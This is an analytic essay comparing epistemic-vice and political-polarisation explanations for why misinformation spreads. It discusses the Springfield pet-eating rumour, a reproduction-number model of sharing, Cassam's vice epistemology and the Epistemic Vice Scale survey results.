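# Epistemic Vices, Politicisation and Polarisation as Explanations for the Spread of Misinformation

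## What has to be explained, and by what

Misinformation is false or misleading content in circulation, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. It became a large research subject around the time of the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election of 2016. Weatherall and O'Connor recount in *Fake News!* (2023) that websites imitating small news organisations were then pushing political stories onto social media. Psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have since offered two broad explanations of why misinformation spreads. One is that some people are gullible, careless or dogmatic thinkers, so they believe false claims and pass them on. The other is that political partisans trust their own side, dislike the opposing one and come to treat some factual questions as questions of loyalty. The choice between these explanations matters for policy, because teaching people to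 reason more carefully is a sensible remedy if misinformation spreads through poor reasoning, but a much less promising one if it spreads because of hostility between parties.

The definition leaves out intention for a practical reason. The person who starts a false story may know it is false, but most people who repeat it believe it. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that if the definition included intention, the same post would change category depending on who shared it.

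### One rumour, from supply to sharing

In 2024 a resident of Springfield, Ohio, wrote in a private Facebook group that a neighbour's daughter had a friend whose lost cat had been found dead, hanging from a tree near a Haitian family's home. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, dates the start of the story to late August. The Daily Beast's *Ohio Migrant Pet Eating Conspiracy’s Patient Zero Heard It Fourth Hand* reports that the story had reached the writer at fourth hand. She later deleted the post, but someone had already taken a screenshot, which supplied the claim in a form that other people could copy.

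Within days, on the eve of the presidential debate in September, references to Haitians eating pets had drawn millions of views on X. A single post by JD Vance, the Republican candidate for vice-president, accounted for 4 million of them, according to CBS News' *JD Vance repeats baseless claim Haitian immigrants are eating pets*. City officials said the same day that they had no credible reports of this. Donald Trump nevertheless repeated the claim in the debate and insisted on it after the moderator corrected him, according to PolitiFact's fact check.

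Many viewers believed the claim. The Hill's *Most Trump supporters believe false claims about Haitian migrants* reports that in a YouGov poll after the debate, 22 per cent of Trump's supporters called it "definitely true", 30 per cent called it "probably true", and 24 per cent were unsure.

People could share the rumour about Haitians eating pets without believing it. Social media personalities with right-leaning followings travelled to Springfield to get clicks, according to KSJD's *How influencers flocked to Springfield chasing debunked rumors and attention* (2024), and one of their videos passed 4.5 million views on YouTube. Memes about the rumour also drew millions of views, according to 10News' *How memes helped fuel unfounded rumors about Haitians eating pets*, and people can pass on a joke without having a view on whether it is true. Each share then exposed new people to the rumour,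 and some of them shared it in turn.

Researchers can measure these stages separately, and a figure for one is a poor guide to the others. Before the US midterm elections of 2026, for example, the company NewsGuard counted 27 false claims that appeared 382 times across twelve platforms, and 14 of the claims had started in a post on X (EconoTimes, *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says*, 2026). These counts measure supply, but not how many people saw the posts or how many of those people believed them.

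### The arithmetic of sharing

Since people share claims they disbelieve and keep quiet about claims they believe, the chance that someone who sees a claim will share it has two parts:

P(share) = P(believe) × P(share if believed) + P(not believe) × P(share if not believed)

In an invented example, one viewer in five believes a rumour. Believers share it with a probability of 0.1, and everyone else with a probability of 0.01. The chance that a viewer shares it is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.028. If each share reaches 40 new viewers, it leads on average to 40 × 0.028 = 1.12 further shares.

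Epidemiologists work with a similar quantity, the basic reproduction number, which *End TB strategy*, a paper on tuberculosis, defines as the average number of secondary cases that an average infectious person causes in a totally susceptible population. Above 1 an outbreak grows and below 1 it dies away. The same holds for the rumour, and modest changes are enough to carry it across the line:

| Case | Chance that a viewer shares | New shares per share |
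|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.028 | 1.12 |
| Half as many viewers believe | 0.019 | 0.76 |
| Believers share half as often | 0.018 | 0.72 |
| Each share reaches 35 viewers instead of 40 | 0.028 | 0.98 |

At 1.12, a hundred shares grow to about 311 in the tenth round. At 0.76, they shrink to six. Halving belief has almost the same effect here as halving believers' sharing, although the first requires people to change their minds and the second only requires them to share less. In the last row, the platform shows each post to slightly fewer people, and nobody's thinking or loyalties change.

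Disbelievers rarely share the rumour, but they outnumber believers four to one, so they produce 0.008 of the 0.028, or 29 per cent of all shares. Even if nobody believed the rumour, each share would still lead to 0.4 more.

The calculation assumes that every viewer is average, but real audiences vary. *End TB strategy* warns against the same simplification in medicine, where some groups run far higher risks than the population around them (twenty times higher for prisoners in Brazil). A vice-presidential candidate with 4 million views reaches far more people than the average user, and one such person can keep a rumour spreading that would have died out among ordinary users.

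### Who believes, how many believe, and why the number changes

Someone who asks why people believed the Springfield rumour may want to know why one voter believed it when the voter next door did not, why about half of Trump's supporters believed it rather than a twentieth, or why that share rose from almost nothing in August to about half by mid-September.

An answer to one question may not answer another. Americans are unlikely to have become much more gullible, or much more attached to their parties, in those three weeks, so neither trait alone can account for the rise. But prominent politicians did take up the story during that time. Gullibility and party loyalty may still have been necessary for this to have the effect it had.

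A simple example shows how different the answers to these questions can be. If a rumour reaches half of a town of 10,000 equally gullible people, who believe any rumour they hear, 5,000 people will believe it and 5,000 will not. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that they differ in what they heard but not in how gullible they are. Gullibility explains none of the difference between them, although nobody would believe the rumour without it. If the rumour instead reaches everyone, but half the town is sceptical, the researcher will conclude that gullibility explains everything and exposure nothing, though belief still requires both.

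Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, made this point about disease. What causes individual cases is a separate question from what causes the incidence rate. Where everybody has the same exposure to a necessary agent, comparing the sick with the healthy will miss that agent and identify only markers of susceptibility. Philosophers who model the spread of belief deliberately use the same logic. O'Connor explains in *Intellectual Vice and Social Networks* (2020) that much of their work treats individuals as cognitively identical, to isolate the effects that social networks or a pull towards conformity can have on a group's beliefs. O'Connor adds that a fuller account must include the differences between people, and wonders whether those with the same vices seek each other out.

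Why so many people hold a false belief is a different question from which people hold it, but the two are easily confused. Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin begin *Epistemic vice predicts acceptance of Covid-19 misinformation* by asking why mistaken beliefs about the disease are "so prevalent", but their survey of 998 US adults measures which respondents held such beliefs. That is worth knowing, but a trait could perfectly separate believers from non-believers without explaining why there were so many believers.

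Most of the evidence on both sides is correlational. A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across a group of people, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. Its square is the explained variance, the share of the differences between people in one quantity that the other accounts for statistically, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 25 per cent. Neither figure establishes a cause, as Meyer and colleagues say of their own results, and both depend on how much the people in the sample differ. If they are all equally gullible, for example, gullibility explains none of the variance.

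### The two explanations in their strongest form

An epistemic vice is a trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically obstructs knowledge and for which a person can be criticised. The second condition excludes incapacities that are not the person's fault, such as Meyer and colleagues' example of a low IQ caused by exposure to lead before birth. Gullibility is the disposition to believe what one is told without enough regard for whether the source deserves to be believed. Carelessness is the disposition to judge claims hastily or without attending to whether they are true. Dogmatism is the disposition to keep a belief whatever the evidence against it. Philosophers disagree about whether a vice must also involve bad motives. A vice explanation explains what someone believes or does by one of their epistemic vices.

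The strongest case for the vice explanation is that false claims reach many people, most of whom do not believe them, and those who do believe them handle evidence differently. Meyer and colleagues give the example of the myth that hand dryers kill the coronavirus. Fact-checkers traced it to a Facebook video of 13 March 2020, which users shared hundreds of thousands of times, and 18 per cent of respondents endorsed it in the survey that May. A person who is indifferent to the truth, or rigid in his views, might accept the video without weighing the evidence or looking for a second opinion. The example suits the vice explanation because it is hard to see what any party stood to gain from the claim. Meyer and colleagues also report that belief in such myths was more closely associated with vice than with political identity. The explanation extends to sharing, since a careless person may forward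 a post without asking whether it is true.

The political explanation draws on several ideas that writers often treat as the same. Partisan identity is a person's sense of belonging to a party or political camp, and co-partisans are people who belong to the same one. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties. Hannon and Edenberg, in *A Guide to Political Epistemology*, distinguish it from issue polarisation, in which the two camps' views on policy move apart. Voters can grow angrier with their opponents without disagreeing with them more. Politicisation is the process by which people's answers to a factual question come to show which political side they are on. Hameleers and van der Meer (2025), in *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism*, describe a broader trend of this kind, in which ideology and party increasingly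 influence what people judge to be true.

These ideas bear on different terms of the formula. Trust in co-partisans raises the chance of belief. The philosopher Boyd Millar holds that our greater confidence in what co-partisans tell us explains, "in large part", why so many people believe so much of the misinformation they meet. Dislike of the other side raises the chance of sharing, with or without belief. Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues (2021) make this claim in the title of their study, *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing*. The same team's Brookings article, *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news*, treats fake news as a symptom of polarised societies. Marie and Petersen's *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025) identifies the impression that one's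 followers share one's politics as a key driver of partisan sharing. Politicisation works more slowly and affects the numbers, as opinions that once had little to do with party begin to follow it.

This view does not require any unusual fault of mind. It also has an advantage over general gullibility, which does not explain why a person's errors would keep favouring one side. A merely gullible voter should believe a false story that embarrasses his own party as readily as one that embarrasses the other.

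The two explanations are compatible so far. Vice might determine which members of a party believe a rumour, while politicisation determines how many do. The explanations compete when their defenders address the same question, for instance when each side claims that its explanation accounts for most of the difference between believers and non-believers, or that it identifies the main reason people share misinformation.

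### Settled falsehoods and open questions

Both explanations need a list of false claims, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg objects to how such lists are made. In *Misinformation Mistakes*, Winsberg (2024) complains that writers on misinformation treat claims "whose epistemological credentials are quite varied" as an all-or-nothing package. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has certainly saved lives. It is much less certain, in Winsberg's view, that the virus behind Covid-19 had a natural origin, and he is fairly confident that not every Covid-19 vaccine brought a net benefit to every person. Treating such claims as a package puts people who doubt the uncertain ones in the same category as people who deny that the pandemic was real.

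Winsberg mainly criticises the philosopher Paul Thagard, whose book he examines at length in his review *Falsehoods Fly* (2024). Thagard argued that after a 2022 paper placed the earliest known COVID-19 cases around a market in Wuhan, only motivated reasoning could explain belief in a laboratory leak. Winsberg replies that two statisticians have since challenged the paper's inference, and that investigators may have found cases near the market because they looked for them there. He also objects that Thagard counts some true statements as misinformation, such as a post about a friend who really did get a blood clot after a vaccination.

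Other researchers dispute several of Winsberg's own judgements about Covid-19, including the high credence he gives to the laboratory leak, but the objection does not depend on them. A vice explanation normally presupposes that the believer has gone wrong. If the question was open, a person who doubted the official answer may have reasoned well, and researchers who score that doubt as an error will mistake disagreement for vice. The same problem can distort comparisons between parties. If a survey counts one side's favoured answers to open questions as errors, that side will look more credulous than it is. Weatherall and O’Connor go further. They review models in which rational people's beliefs diverge even though they see the same evidence, and conclude that in such situations the label "misinformation" expresses little more than the background beliefs of whoever applies it. They accept,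 though, that evidence effectively settles some matters.

The safeguard is to put most weight on claims that the evidence had already settled when researchers asked about them, and to treat misleading truths and open questions separately. The Springfield rumour meets that standard fairly well, because neither the city nor its police had a credible report of a stolen pet. Most of the items that Meyer and colleagues took from the World Health Organization's list of myths also meet it, such as the claims that houseflies transmit Covid-19 or that drinking bleach prevents it. Their item about regularly rinsing the nose with saline is weaker, because in May 2020 the claim that this helps prevent infection lacked good evidence but had not been refuted.

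## How an epistemic vice would lead to a false belief

To explain a false belief by an epistemic vice, one has to show how the vice led the person from the information they received to that belief, or kept the belief in place afterwards. The study of these vices is called vice epistemology. Nguyen (2022), who prefers to look at the environments in which people form beliefs, writes in *Hostile Epistemology* that vice epistemology attributes the misinformation crisis to people's bad epistemic character. Quassim Cassam, who named the field, has worked out this explanation in the most detail and has also become one of its more searching critics.

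### Gullibility, carelessness and dogmatism

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that a certain claim is true, which makes the odds 1 to 9. She then finds an article asserting it on a website that will publish almost anything. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, she should multiply her odds by how many times more likely the site would be to publish the article if the claim were true than if it were false. If it would be twice as likely, her odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 per cent. She should still think the claim is probably false.

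A gullible reader sees the same article but trusts the website as if it were a careful newspaper. If she uses a likelihood ratio of 20, her odds become 20 to 9, which makes her 69 per cent confident. Gullibility affects a person when she acquires a belief, leading her to believe whatever the source asserts.

A careless reader can end up as confident as a gullible one without overrating the website, because she never considers what kind of website it is. If a friend asked, she might readily agree that it is unreliable, whereas the gullible reader would vouch for it. The careless reader fails at the stage of checking, when she could still look at the source or seek a second opinion. Carelessness should produce errors in all directions, including the hasty rejection of true claims that sound odd.

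Now suppose that an expert report contradicts the article, and that such a report would be thirty times more likely if the claim were false than if it were true. A reader who started at 69 per cent and gave the report its proper weight would drop to about 7 per cent. A dogmatic reader would stay at 69 per cent. Dogmatism affects how people revise beliefs they already hold, so it cannot produce the original error, and it preserves true beliefs just as well as false ones.

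Gullibility and dogmatism therefore have opposite effects on how easily a person can be corrected. A gullible person who reads the expert report will believe it too, so corrections should work if they reach her. Where they do reach people, gullibility alone will not explain a false belief that lasts for years.

The same person can be both gullible and dogmatic. She may be gullible about a subject that is new to her and dogmatic once she has made up her mind, so her opinion depends on whose account she heard first. Or she may trust some sources far too much and others far too little. Party loyalty is one possible explanation for which sources she trusts.

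### The case of Oliver

*Vice Epistemology* (Cassam, 2016) describes a fictional conspiracy theorist called Oliver, who has this lopsided pattern of trust. Oliver spends much of his spare time reading about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and considers himself something of an expert on them. He believes that explosives planted beforehand by government agents brought down the World Trade Center towers. He can give two reasons for this belief, both false. An article on a conspiracy website persuaded him that aircraft could not have destroyed the towers, and he thinks the debris contained traces of explosives.

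Cassam thinks this list of reasons leaves the belief largely unexplained, because it doesn't show why such poor reasons impress Oliver. He proposes that Oliver's intellectual character explains this. Oliver relies on dubious websites, paranoid talk radio and a small circle of like-minded friends. When experts rebut his theory, he replies that of course they would say that. Cassam calls him gullible about bad sources and cynical about good ones. Oliver lacks discernment, which Cassam places midway between gullibility and cynicism.

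Oliver's vices explain why certain things seem to him like reasons to believe the theory, though the vices are not themselves among his reasons. Cassam argues that if Oliver were not so cynical about the official studies, he would accept that the aircraft could have brought down the towers, and he would lose his main argument for explosives. The whole explanation depends on conditionals like this one. If it is right, removing the vice would end his belief even if the websites stayed the same.

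Oliver's cynicism also has the same effect as dogmatism. He counts each expert rebuttal as further evidence of a conspiracy, so corrections make him more confident. He would have trouble noticing this, and could agree with everything Cassam writes about vice while denying that it applied to him.

### Bad effects or bad motives?

Oliver wants to know what happened on 11 September and works hard to find out. Whether someone with such motives can have an epistemic vice depends on what makes a trait a vice.

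In 2016 Cassam defined a vice of intellectual character as a trait that impedes "effective and responsible inquiry". Critics could object that this is circular if responsible inquiry just means inquiry as an intellectually virtuous person conducts it. Cassam replied that inquiry is effective if it tends to produce knowledge and responsible if the evidence guides it, and that neither description mentions virtue. Dolin (2025) suggests in *Against obstructivism* that the worry still led him to change the definition. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Cassam defined vices by their effect on knowledge itself, a view he calls obstructivism. He explained in an interview with Marshall, also titled *Vices of the Mind*, that a vice must obstruct knowledge systematically but need not do so every time.

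Cassam treats knowledge as roughly justified true belief, so a vice can obstruct it by giving people false beliefs, leaving them too unsure to believe anything, or leaving their true beliefs without justification. Only the first involves believing misinformation. For example, someone who dogmatically believes that vaccines are safe has a vice on this theory, even though the belief is true.

Cassam also distinguishes blame, which requires some control over the trait, from criticism, which does not. He borrows the philosopher Heather Battaly's example of a young man whom the Taliban raised to be dogmatic and who cannot now change. Cassam does not blame the man, but thinks his dogmatism still reflects badly on him.

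The rival theory holds that vices are bad because of the bad motives behind them. Cassam objects that gullible people may want the truth as much as anyone, and Oliver plainly does. Tanesini (2020) replies in *Vices of the Mind, by Quassim Cassam* that people's real motives may differ from the ones they would give. Arrogant people may sincerely say that they care about the truth when they are driven by a wish to feel superior, which would explain why they humiliate those who disagree. The reply works less well for gullibility. Tanesini proposes that gullible people want to believe what others tell them, but this adds little to calling them gullible.

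Dolin, who also favours bringing motives into the theory, argues that obstructing knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for vice. Someone absorbed in celebrity gossip may acquire a great deal of knowledge, yet deserve criticism for neglecting everything more important. Someone who rages while waiting for information that nobody can hurry is intellectually impatient, although the rage does not deprive him of any knowledge. Dolin also describes people who obstruct their own knowledge innocently. Some of them were taught at home or in church to believe obediently and now insist on thinking for themselves, but they have not learned how to gather or weigh evidence, and many of their beliefs lack good grounds. Dolin thinks it would be wrong to criticise them while they are sincerely trying and have not refused guidance.

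The inept independent thinker is an important example for misinformation, because he resembles people who research vaccines on the internet and reach the wrong conclusion. The examples of gossip and impatience matter little here, since neither leads to a false belief. Both theories can explain the inept thinker's error in the same way, but they disagree about whether his habit is a vice. Researchers can therefore test whether the habit causes false beliefs without settling the philosophical dispute. The dispute does affect how many false beliefs vice can explain, since a theory that requires bad motives excludes everyone who reasons badly in good faith.

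### The charge of circularity

A critic might say that Cassam explains Oliver's belief by Oliver's gullibility, and that the belief is the only evidence that Oliver is gullible. *Misunderstanding vaccine hesitancy* (Cassam, 2021) describes someone who reasons this way. This person concludes that a man is gullible because only a gullible person could believe some of the things he believes, such as that a vaccine causes autism, and then cites his gullibility to explain why he believes it.

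The woman in Cassam's example may be right that the man is gullible. People often infer a cause from its effect, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. But the doctor can order a blood test and knows what else causes fevers, while the woman has no separate test for gullibility and has not considered any other explanation.

In 2016 Cassam looked for separate evidence in psychological studies of real conspiracy theorists. Viren Swami and colleagues had found that the best predictor of belief in conspiracy theories about 11 September was belief in other conspiracy theories. Other psychologists took such findings as evidence of a "conspiracy mentality", a general tendency to blame important events on conspiracies, which Cassam regards as a character trait. On its own, however, this explanation is still circular, because it explains belief in one conspiracy theory by a tendency to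 believe conspiracy theories.

A study by Swami's team in Austria gives the idea better support. The researchers used a fictitious conspiracy theory about the success of Red Bull, which participants could hardly have picked up from friends or websites. People who believed in paranormal phenomena were more likely to accept it. This suggests a style of thinking that carries over from one subject to another, although Cassam acknowledges that such research does not test whether that style comes from more familiar vices such as gullibility.

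Swami and colleagues also linked conspiracist thinking to intellectual curiosity and an active imagination, which most people would call virtues. Cassam answers that these traits become vices when good judgement does not restrain them. That may be true, but it weakens his case, because the explanation becomes circular again if researchers can relabel any trait as a vice once they find it in people with false beliefs. To avoid this, they need a measure of the trait that does not refer to the belief, and must apply it to both believers and non-believers. Questionnaires such as the one Meyer and colleagues used are an attempt to provide such a measure.

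### Do stable traits explain much?

Other critics doubt that character explains much of what anyone does. Situationists hold that circumstances predict how people will behave in a new situation much better than their character does. Mark Alfano extended the argument to thinking, citing experiments in which people reasoned more creatively and flexibly after receiving candy, solving anagrams or watching a comedy. If such trivial things make the difference, it seems idle to credit people with a stable trait of creativity. (Alfano has since helped to measure epistemic vice, as one of Meyer's co-authors.)

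Cassam replies that Alfano's examples concern virtues, which may well be rare, whereas vices are common. He also finds it incredible that people like Oliver are gullible or closed-minded depending on their mood or the weather. His view is plausible, but he invented Oliver and chose his character traits. Cassam adds that the situational influences found in research on real conspiracy theorists are unsurprising, such as exposure to conspiracy theories. That is a fair answer to someone who claims that smells and sweets govern our thinking. But it means Cassam concedes a lot about the spread of misinformation, because exposure can largely determine how many people believe a rumour, even if its effect is unsurprising.

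Cassam's best reply is that character traits need not be perfectly consistent. A generous person sometimes walks past someone in need, and a careful driver may be a careless cook. Similarly, Oliver might compare mortgages sensibly and still be gullible about politics. Cassam thinks most traits show up in more than one situation but not in every situation.

This makes traits more believable but less explanatory, because something else has to explain why Oliver is sensible about some subjects and not others. A bad mortgage would cost him money, whereas a false belief about 11 September does him very little harm and may earn him his friends' respect. If that is why he is careful about one and not the other, his circumstances and loyalties partly explain what Cassam attributes to his character.

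Some false beliefs may also come from faults in thinking that are not vices. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Cassam cites, traces many false beliefs to ordinary limits on how people process information, such as a tendency to misread random events. It would be odd to criticise one person for a limitation that nearly everyone shares. Cassam accepts that many factors contribute to strange beliefs, and claims only that intellectual character is a significant one.

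### Parents who refused the MMR vaccine

In 1998 *The Lancet* published a report by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Later research found no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The journal retracted the report, the *British Medical Journal* called it fraudulent, and in 2010 the General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register. British health officials had aimed to vaccinate 95 per cent of children, enough for herd immunity. By 2002 uptake had fallen below 85 per cent, and as low as 71 per cent in some areas.

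Many of the parents who refused were middle-class and well educated, so commentators could not easily blame ignorance for their decision. Some blamed gullibility or dogmatism instead. Michael Fitzpatrick, who wrote a book on the affair, saw dogmatism in a mother who told a US congressional hearing that parents like her had done thousands of hours of research and knew what had happened to their children. The philosopher Ian James Kidd calls accusing others of epistemic vice "vice-charging".

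Cassam compared these charges with what sociologists and anthropologists learned by talking to parents. Jennifer Reich, and separately Melissa Leach and James Fairhead, found parents who refused to simply trust what doctors or drug companies told them. They read, consulted other parents and considered their own child's particular weaknesses. Those in Reich's study who refused MMR accepted the tetanus vaccine because tetanus seemed a more real danger to them.

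Cassam concludes that the parents who believed Wakefield were not gullible. They misjudged one source, but gullibility is a general trait, so gullible parents would have been easily led by other sources too. He does not think they were dogmatic either, because many had no opinion about the vaccine before they had children, and those who rejected the official advice kept studying it, if only to rebut it.

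Other parents did not believe Wakefield, but found the conflicting claims confusing and refused the vaccine because that seemed the cautious choice. The uptake figures, which count refusals, therefore cannot show how many people held a false belief. In Marshall's interview, Cassam had described how parents who had been confident that the vaccine was safe lost that confidence, and so no longer knew that it was safe, even if they never came to believe that it was dangerous.

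Parts of Cassam's defence of the parents are questionable. He argues that they are not gullible because they trust selectively, but in 2016 he wrote that a gullible person need not be consistently gullible. Oliver also trusts at least as selectively as the parents do, so the same argument should show that he is not gullible either. Cassam's argument about dogmatism depends on defining it as an unwillingness to engage seriously with alternatives. By that definition, someone who studies the official advice only to rebut it might not be dogmatic, even if she would keep her belief whatever the evidence.

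Cassam also suggests that some parents may not have been mistaken, because they were asking about the risk to their own child, not to children in general. But parents who know of nothing unusual about their child have no better estimate of that risk than the figures for children in general. He concedes that parents may overestimate their own expertise, which he counts as a vice. The research may show that many of them were neither gullible nor dogmatic, but overconfidence remains a possible explanation.

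Cassam's strongest point is that many of the parents who did vaccinate accepted official guidance without question, yet nobody calls them gullible. A researcher might well find that they believed what they were told more readily than the parents who refused. Cassam suspects that those who refused had no more epistemic vices than the average person. If he is right, vice does not explain which parents refused. It is also a poor explanation of the fall in uptake, since there is little reason to think that British parents became more gullible or dogmatic within four years.

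Cassam argues that people who charge others with vice are often myopic, because they overlook the reasons that the other person would give. They oversimplify when they trace a belief to one cause. They also tend to be overconfident about their insight into other minds, and the charge can express an arrogant sense of superiority. In a note, Cassam admits that he has made such charges himself, though he still holds that some vice explanations are correct.

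Dolin finds this new caution hard to reconcile with obstructivism. Cassam argued in 2024 that talking to people can reveal motives and thinking that cast doubt on the charge of vice. Dolin asks why good motives should count in anyone's defence if motives have no bearing on what makes a trait a vice. Cassam could answer that such conversations also reveal how people handle evidence. A parent who checks her sources carefully may lack the obstructive habit, whatever her motives.

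### From character to politics

Cassam had begun to move away from explanations based on character before he wrote about the MMR vaccine. "I now see conspiracy theories in political rather than epistemological terms," he told Marshall in an interview that preceded his book *Conspiracy Theories* (2019). He argued that such theories typically serve to advance a political agenda. Holocaust denial, for example, promotes antisemitism whatever the intentions of the person spreading it.

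This explains why political movements produce and promote conspiracy theories better than it explains why a particular reader believes one. Cassam made a similar distinction in a commentary in *Social Virtue Epistemology* (2022, edited by Alfano, Klein and de Ridder). People who invent conspiracy theories may not believe them, so it would be a mistake to ask which vice led them to do so. Among people who do believe them, he wrote, political affiliation and intellectual character both matter. Ideology helps determine which theories a person accepts. Supporters of free markets, for instance, are more likely to endorse conspiracy theories about climate change.

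Marco Meyer and Alfano, replying in the same volume, suggested that social causes may best explain why a conspiracy theory tempts people, while intellectual virtue helps some of them to resist it. On this view, an epistemic vice can lead to a false belief just by weakening a person's resistance to it.

Cassam has since extended his doubts to politicians. In the interview with Marshall, he attributed the conduct of several prominent Brexit supporters to "epistemic insouciance", a casual indifference to the facts that mainly produces bullshit. He is much more sceptical about such diagnoses in *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026). He argues that progressives who dismissed Boris Johnson and Donald Trump as bullshitters excused themselves from seriously explaining why so many people voted for them.

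Cassam's main example is the Leave campaign's claim that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week. That was the gross figure, and the net figure was closer to £175 million. Dominic Cummings, who helped run the campaign, said it used the gross figure to start an argument, expecting voters to find even the net figure too high. People who deliberately choose a misleading number are not careless about the facts. Cassam adds that indifference to the truth is hard to establish in anyone, including oneself. The essay does not discuss epistemic vice by name, but this difficulty applies to his earlier diagnosis of insouciance.

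Vice can still offer a more limited kind of explanation. Tanesini argues that vices and social structures are complementary causes, because people act from their characters, and social forces shape both those characters and the situations people act in. Which cause to emphasise depends on what we want to know. The vices of those who believed a rumour explain little about why it reached millions of people or why a campaign chose to spread it. Vice is a more promising explanation when two people with the same politics see the same false claim and have the same corrections available, but only one of them goes on believing it.

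## The Epistemic Vice Scale and what it predicts

In their Covid-19 survey, Meyer and colleagues measured vice with their own questionnaire, the Epistemic Vice Scale. Between 8 and 10 May 2020 they paid 998 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to complete the scale, judge a list of myths about the disease and answer nine other psychological questionnaires. Of the participants, 63 per cent were men, 47 per cent were Democrats and 38 per cent were Republicans. About 68 per cent reported having at least a bachelor's degree, more than twice the share in the general population.

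### Ten statements about oneself

The scale has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four express indifference to knowledge. People who agree with them are not very interested in understanding things or the reasons for them, are not curious to learn, and don't much enjoy gaining knowledge. The other six express rigidity. People who agree with them value a stable worldview above an open mind, decide quickly and by gut feeling, are too confident in their opinions, have strong opinions on subjects they know little about, and feel sure of their views without much evidence.

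Meyer, Alfano and de Bruin (2021) explain in *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* how they arrived at these ten items. They began with five vices: closed-mindedness, sloppiness, obstinacy, apathy and diffidence, which is a fear of embarrassment that keeps people from asking questions. Answers to the statements about closed-mindedness, sloppiness and obstinacy were correlated, so these statements became the rigidity items. The surviving statements about apathy became the indifference items.

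A high rigidity score does not show whether a person judged a claim too hastily or refused to give it up, because rigidity combines sloppiness, which is close to carelessness, with obstinacy, which is close to dogmatism. The scale also has no statements about gullibility. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover "excessive malleability", so their results cannot show whether gullible people believe more misinformation.

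A different questionnaire does include something like gullibility, called credulity. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* reports a survey of about 700 people in which a general tendency to believe in conspiracies had a correlation of only 0.23 with credulity and 0.30 with mistrust. Both correlations are positive, as Cassam's portrait of Oliver would suggest, but credulity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance and mistrust for 9 per cent.

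### The results

Respondents also rated each of the ten Covid-19 myths from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The least believed myth was that 5G mobile networks spread the disease, which 11 per cent rated probably or definitely true, while 23 per cent gave those ratings to the most believed, that people who can hold their breath for ten seconds without discomfort do not have the disease. Meyer and colleagues averaged each person's ratings, leaving out any "don't know" answers.

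The correlation between the vice score and belief in the myths was 0.76, so the score accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in belief. Few questionnaires in this field predict anything so well. Eighty per cent of the 78 respondents with a vice score above 4 endorsed five or more myths, compared with 2 per cent of the 751 who scored 3 or lower.

Other measures were much worse at predicting belief in the myths. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions whose intuitive answers are wrong, had a correlation of −0.39 with belief. The correlation for party was less than a third of that for vice, with Republicans believing slightly more of the myths. Among Republicans alone, the correlation between vice and belief was still 0.75. This comparison is the most important one for a vice explanation, because these people share a party and still differ in what they believe.

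Meyer and colleagues then asked how much the scale adds to what other measures already explain. They first predicted belief in the myths from the other measures, then added the two parts of the vice scale.

| Measures already included | Variance explained without the vice scale | With the vice scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 15% | 59% |
| Dogmatism questionnaire | 22% | 59% |
| All demographic variables, including party and religion | 37% | 63% |
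| All of these and the other psychological measures | 58% | 67% |

The third row supports the headline claim that vice raises the explained variance from about one third to two thirds. In the last row, the scale adds only 9 percentage points, because the other measures already explain most of the same variance. The scale explains about 58 per cent by itself, as do all the other measures together, so they share roughly 49 of the 67 points explained in total. The calculation cannot attribute this shared variance to either.

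How much this matters depends on what the scale overlaps with. Several of the other questionnaires measure dogmatism, open-mindedness and reliance on intuition. If the scale shares variance with those, a defender of the vice explanation can reasonably say that they all measure epistemic vice. Overlap with age, religion or party would be more damaging to that explanation. *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism* argues that a good vice explanation should make clear how much is due to vice, to a person's situation and to anything else. This study cannot do that for the 49 shared points.

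### Myths that gave party little to explain

Party may have been a weak predictor largely because of the myths chosen. Neither party had a position on whether houseflies carry the virus or whether adding pepper to meals prevents infection. A survey of such claims can show that vice predicts belief in mostly apolitical myths better than party does, but not which would better predict belief in a rumour about a candidate.

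The validation study provides a partial check. Its respondents also answered questions about five conspiracy theories, including the claims that Barack Obama was not born in the United States and that the financier George Soros has a hidden plan to control the government and media. They judged four fake news articles as well, one of which presented the coronavirus as a manufactured bioweapon. The vice scale's correlations were still at least 0.68 for both sets.

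Party mattered a little more for belief in the conspiracy theories and fake news than for belief in the Covid-19 myths. After Meyer and colleagues controlled for vice and everything else they measured, strong Republicans and strong Democrats differed by only 0.05 standard deviations in their belief in the Covid-19 myths, compared with 0.18 for the conspiracy theories and 0.17 for the fake news. (The standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average.) How much party explains therefore depends partly on which claims researchers pick, although even the larger gaps are modest.

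The validation paper contains two studies. The one with these questions appears to use the same 998 people as the Covid-19 paper, since the number of respondents, their demographics and the scale's statistics all match. Its results are therefore not an independent replication, and any fault in the sample would affect every result so far.

### People who agree with everything

Agreement counts as vice on all ten statements of the vice scale and as false belief on all ten myths. Someone who agrees with every survey statement, even without reading it, will therefore score high on both. Psychologists call this tendency to agree acquiescence.

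Meyer and colleagues included two true claims about Covid-19 to check the quality of the answers. About 90 per cent of respondents agreed that some infected people have no symptoms and that older people are more likely to die, so it is unlikely that many people answered at random. This check cannot detect acquiescence, because a person who agrees with everything also agrees with the true claims.

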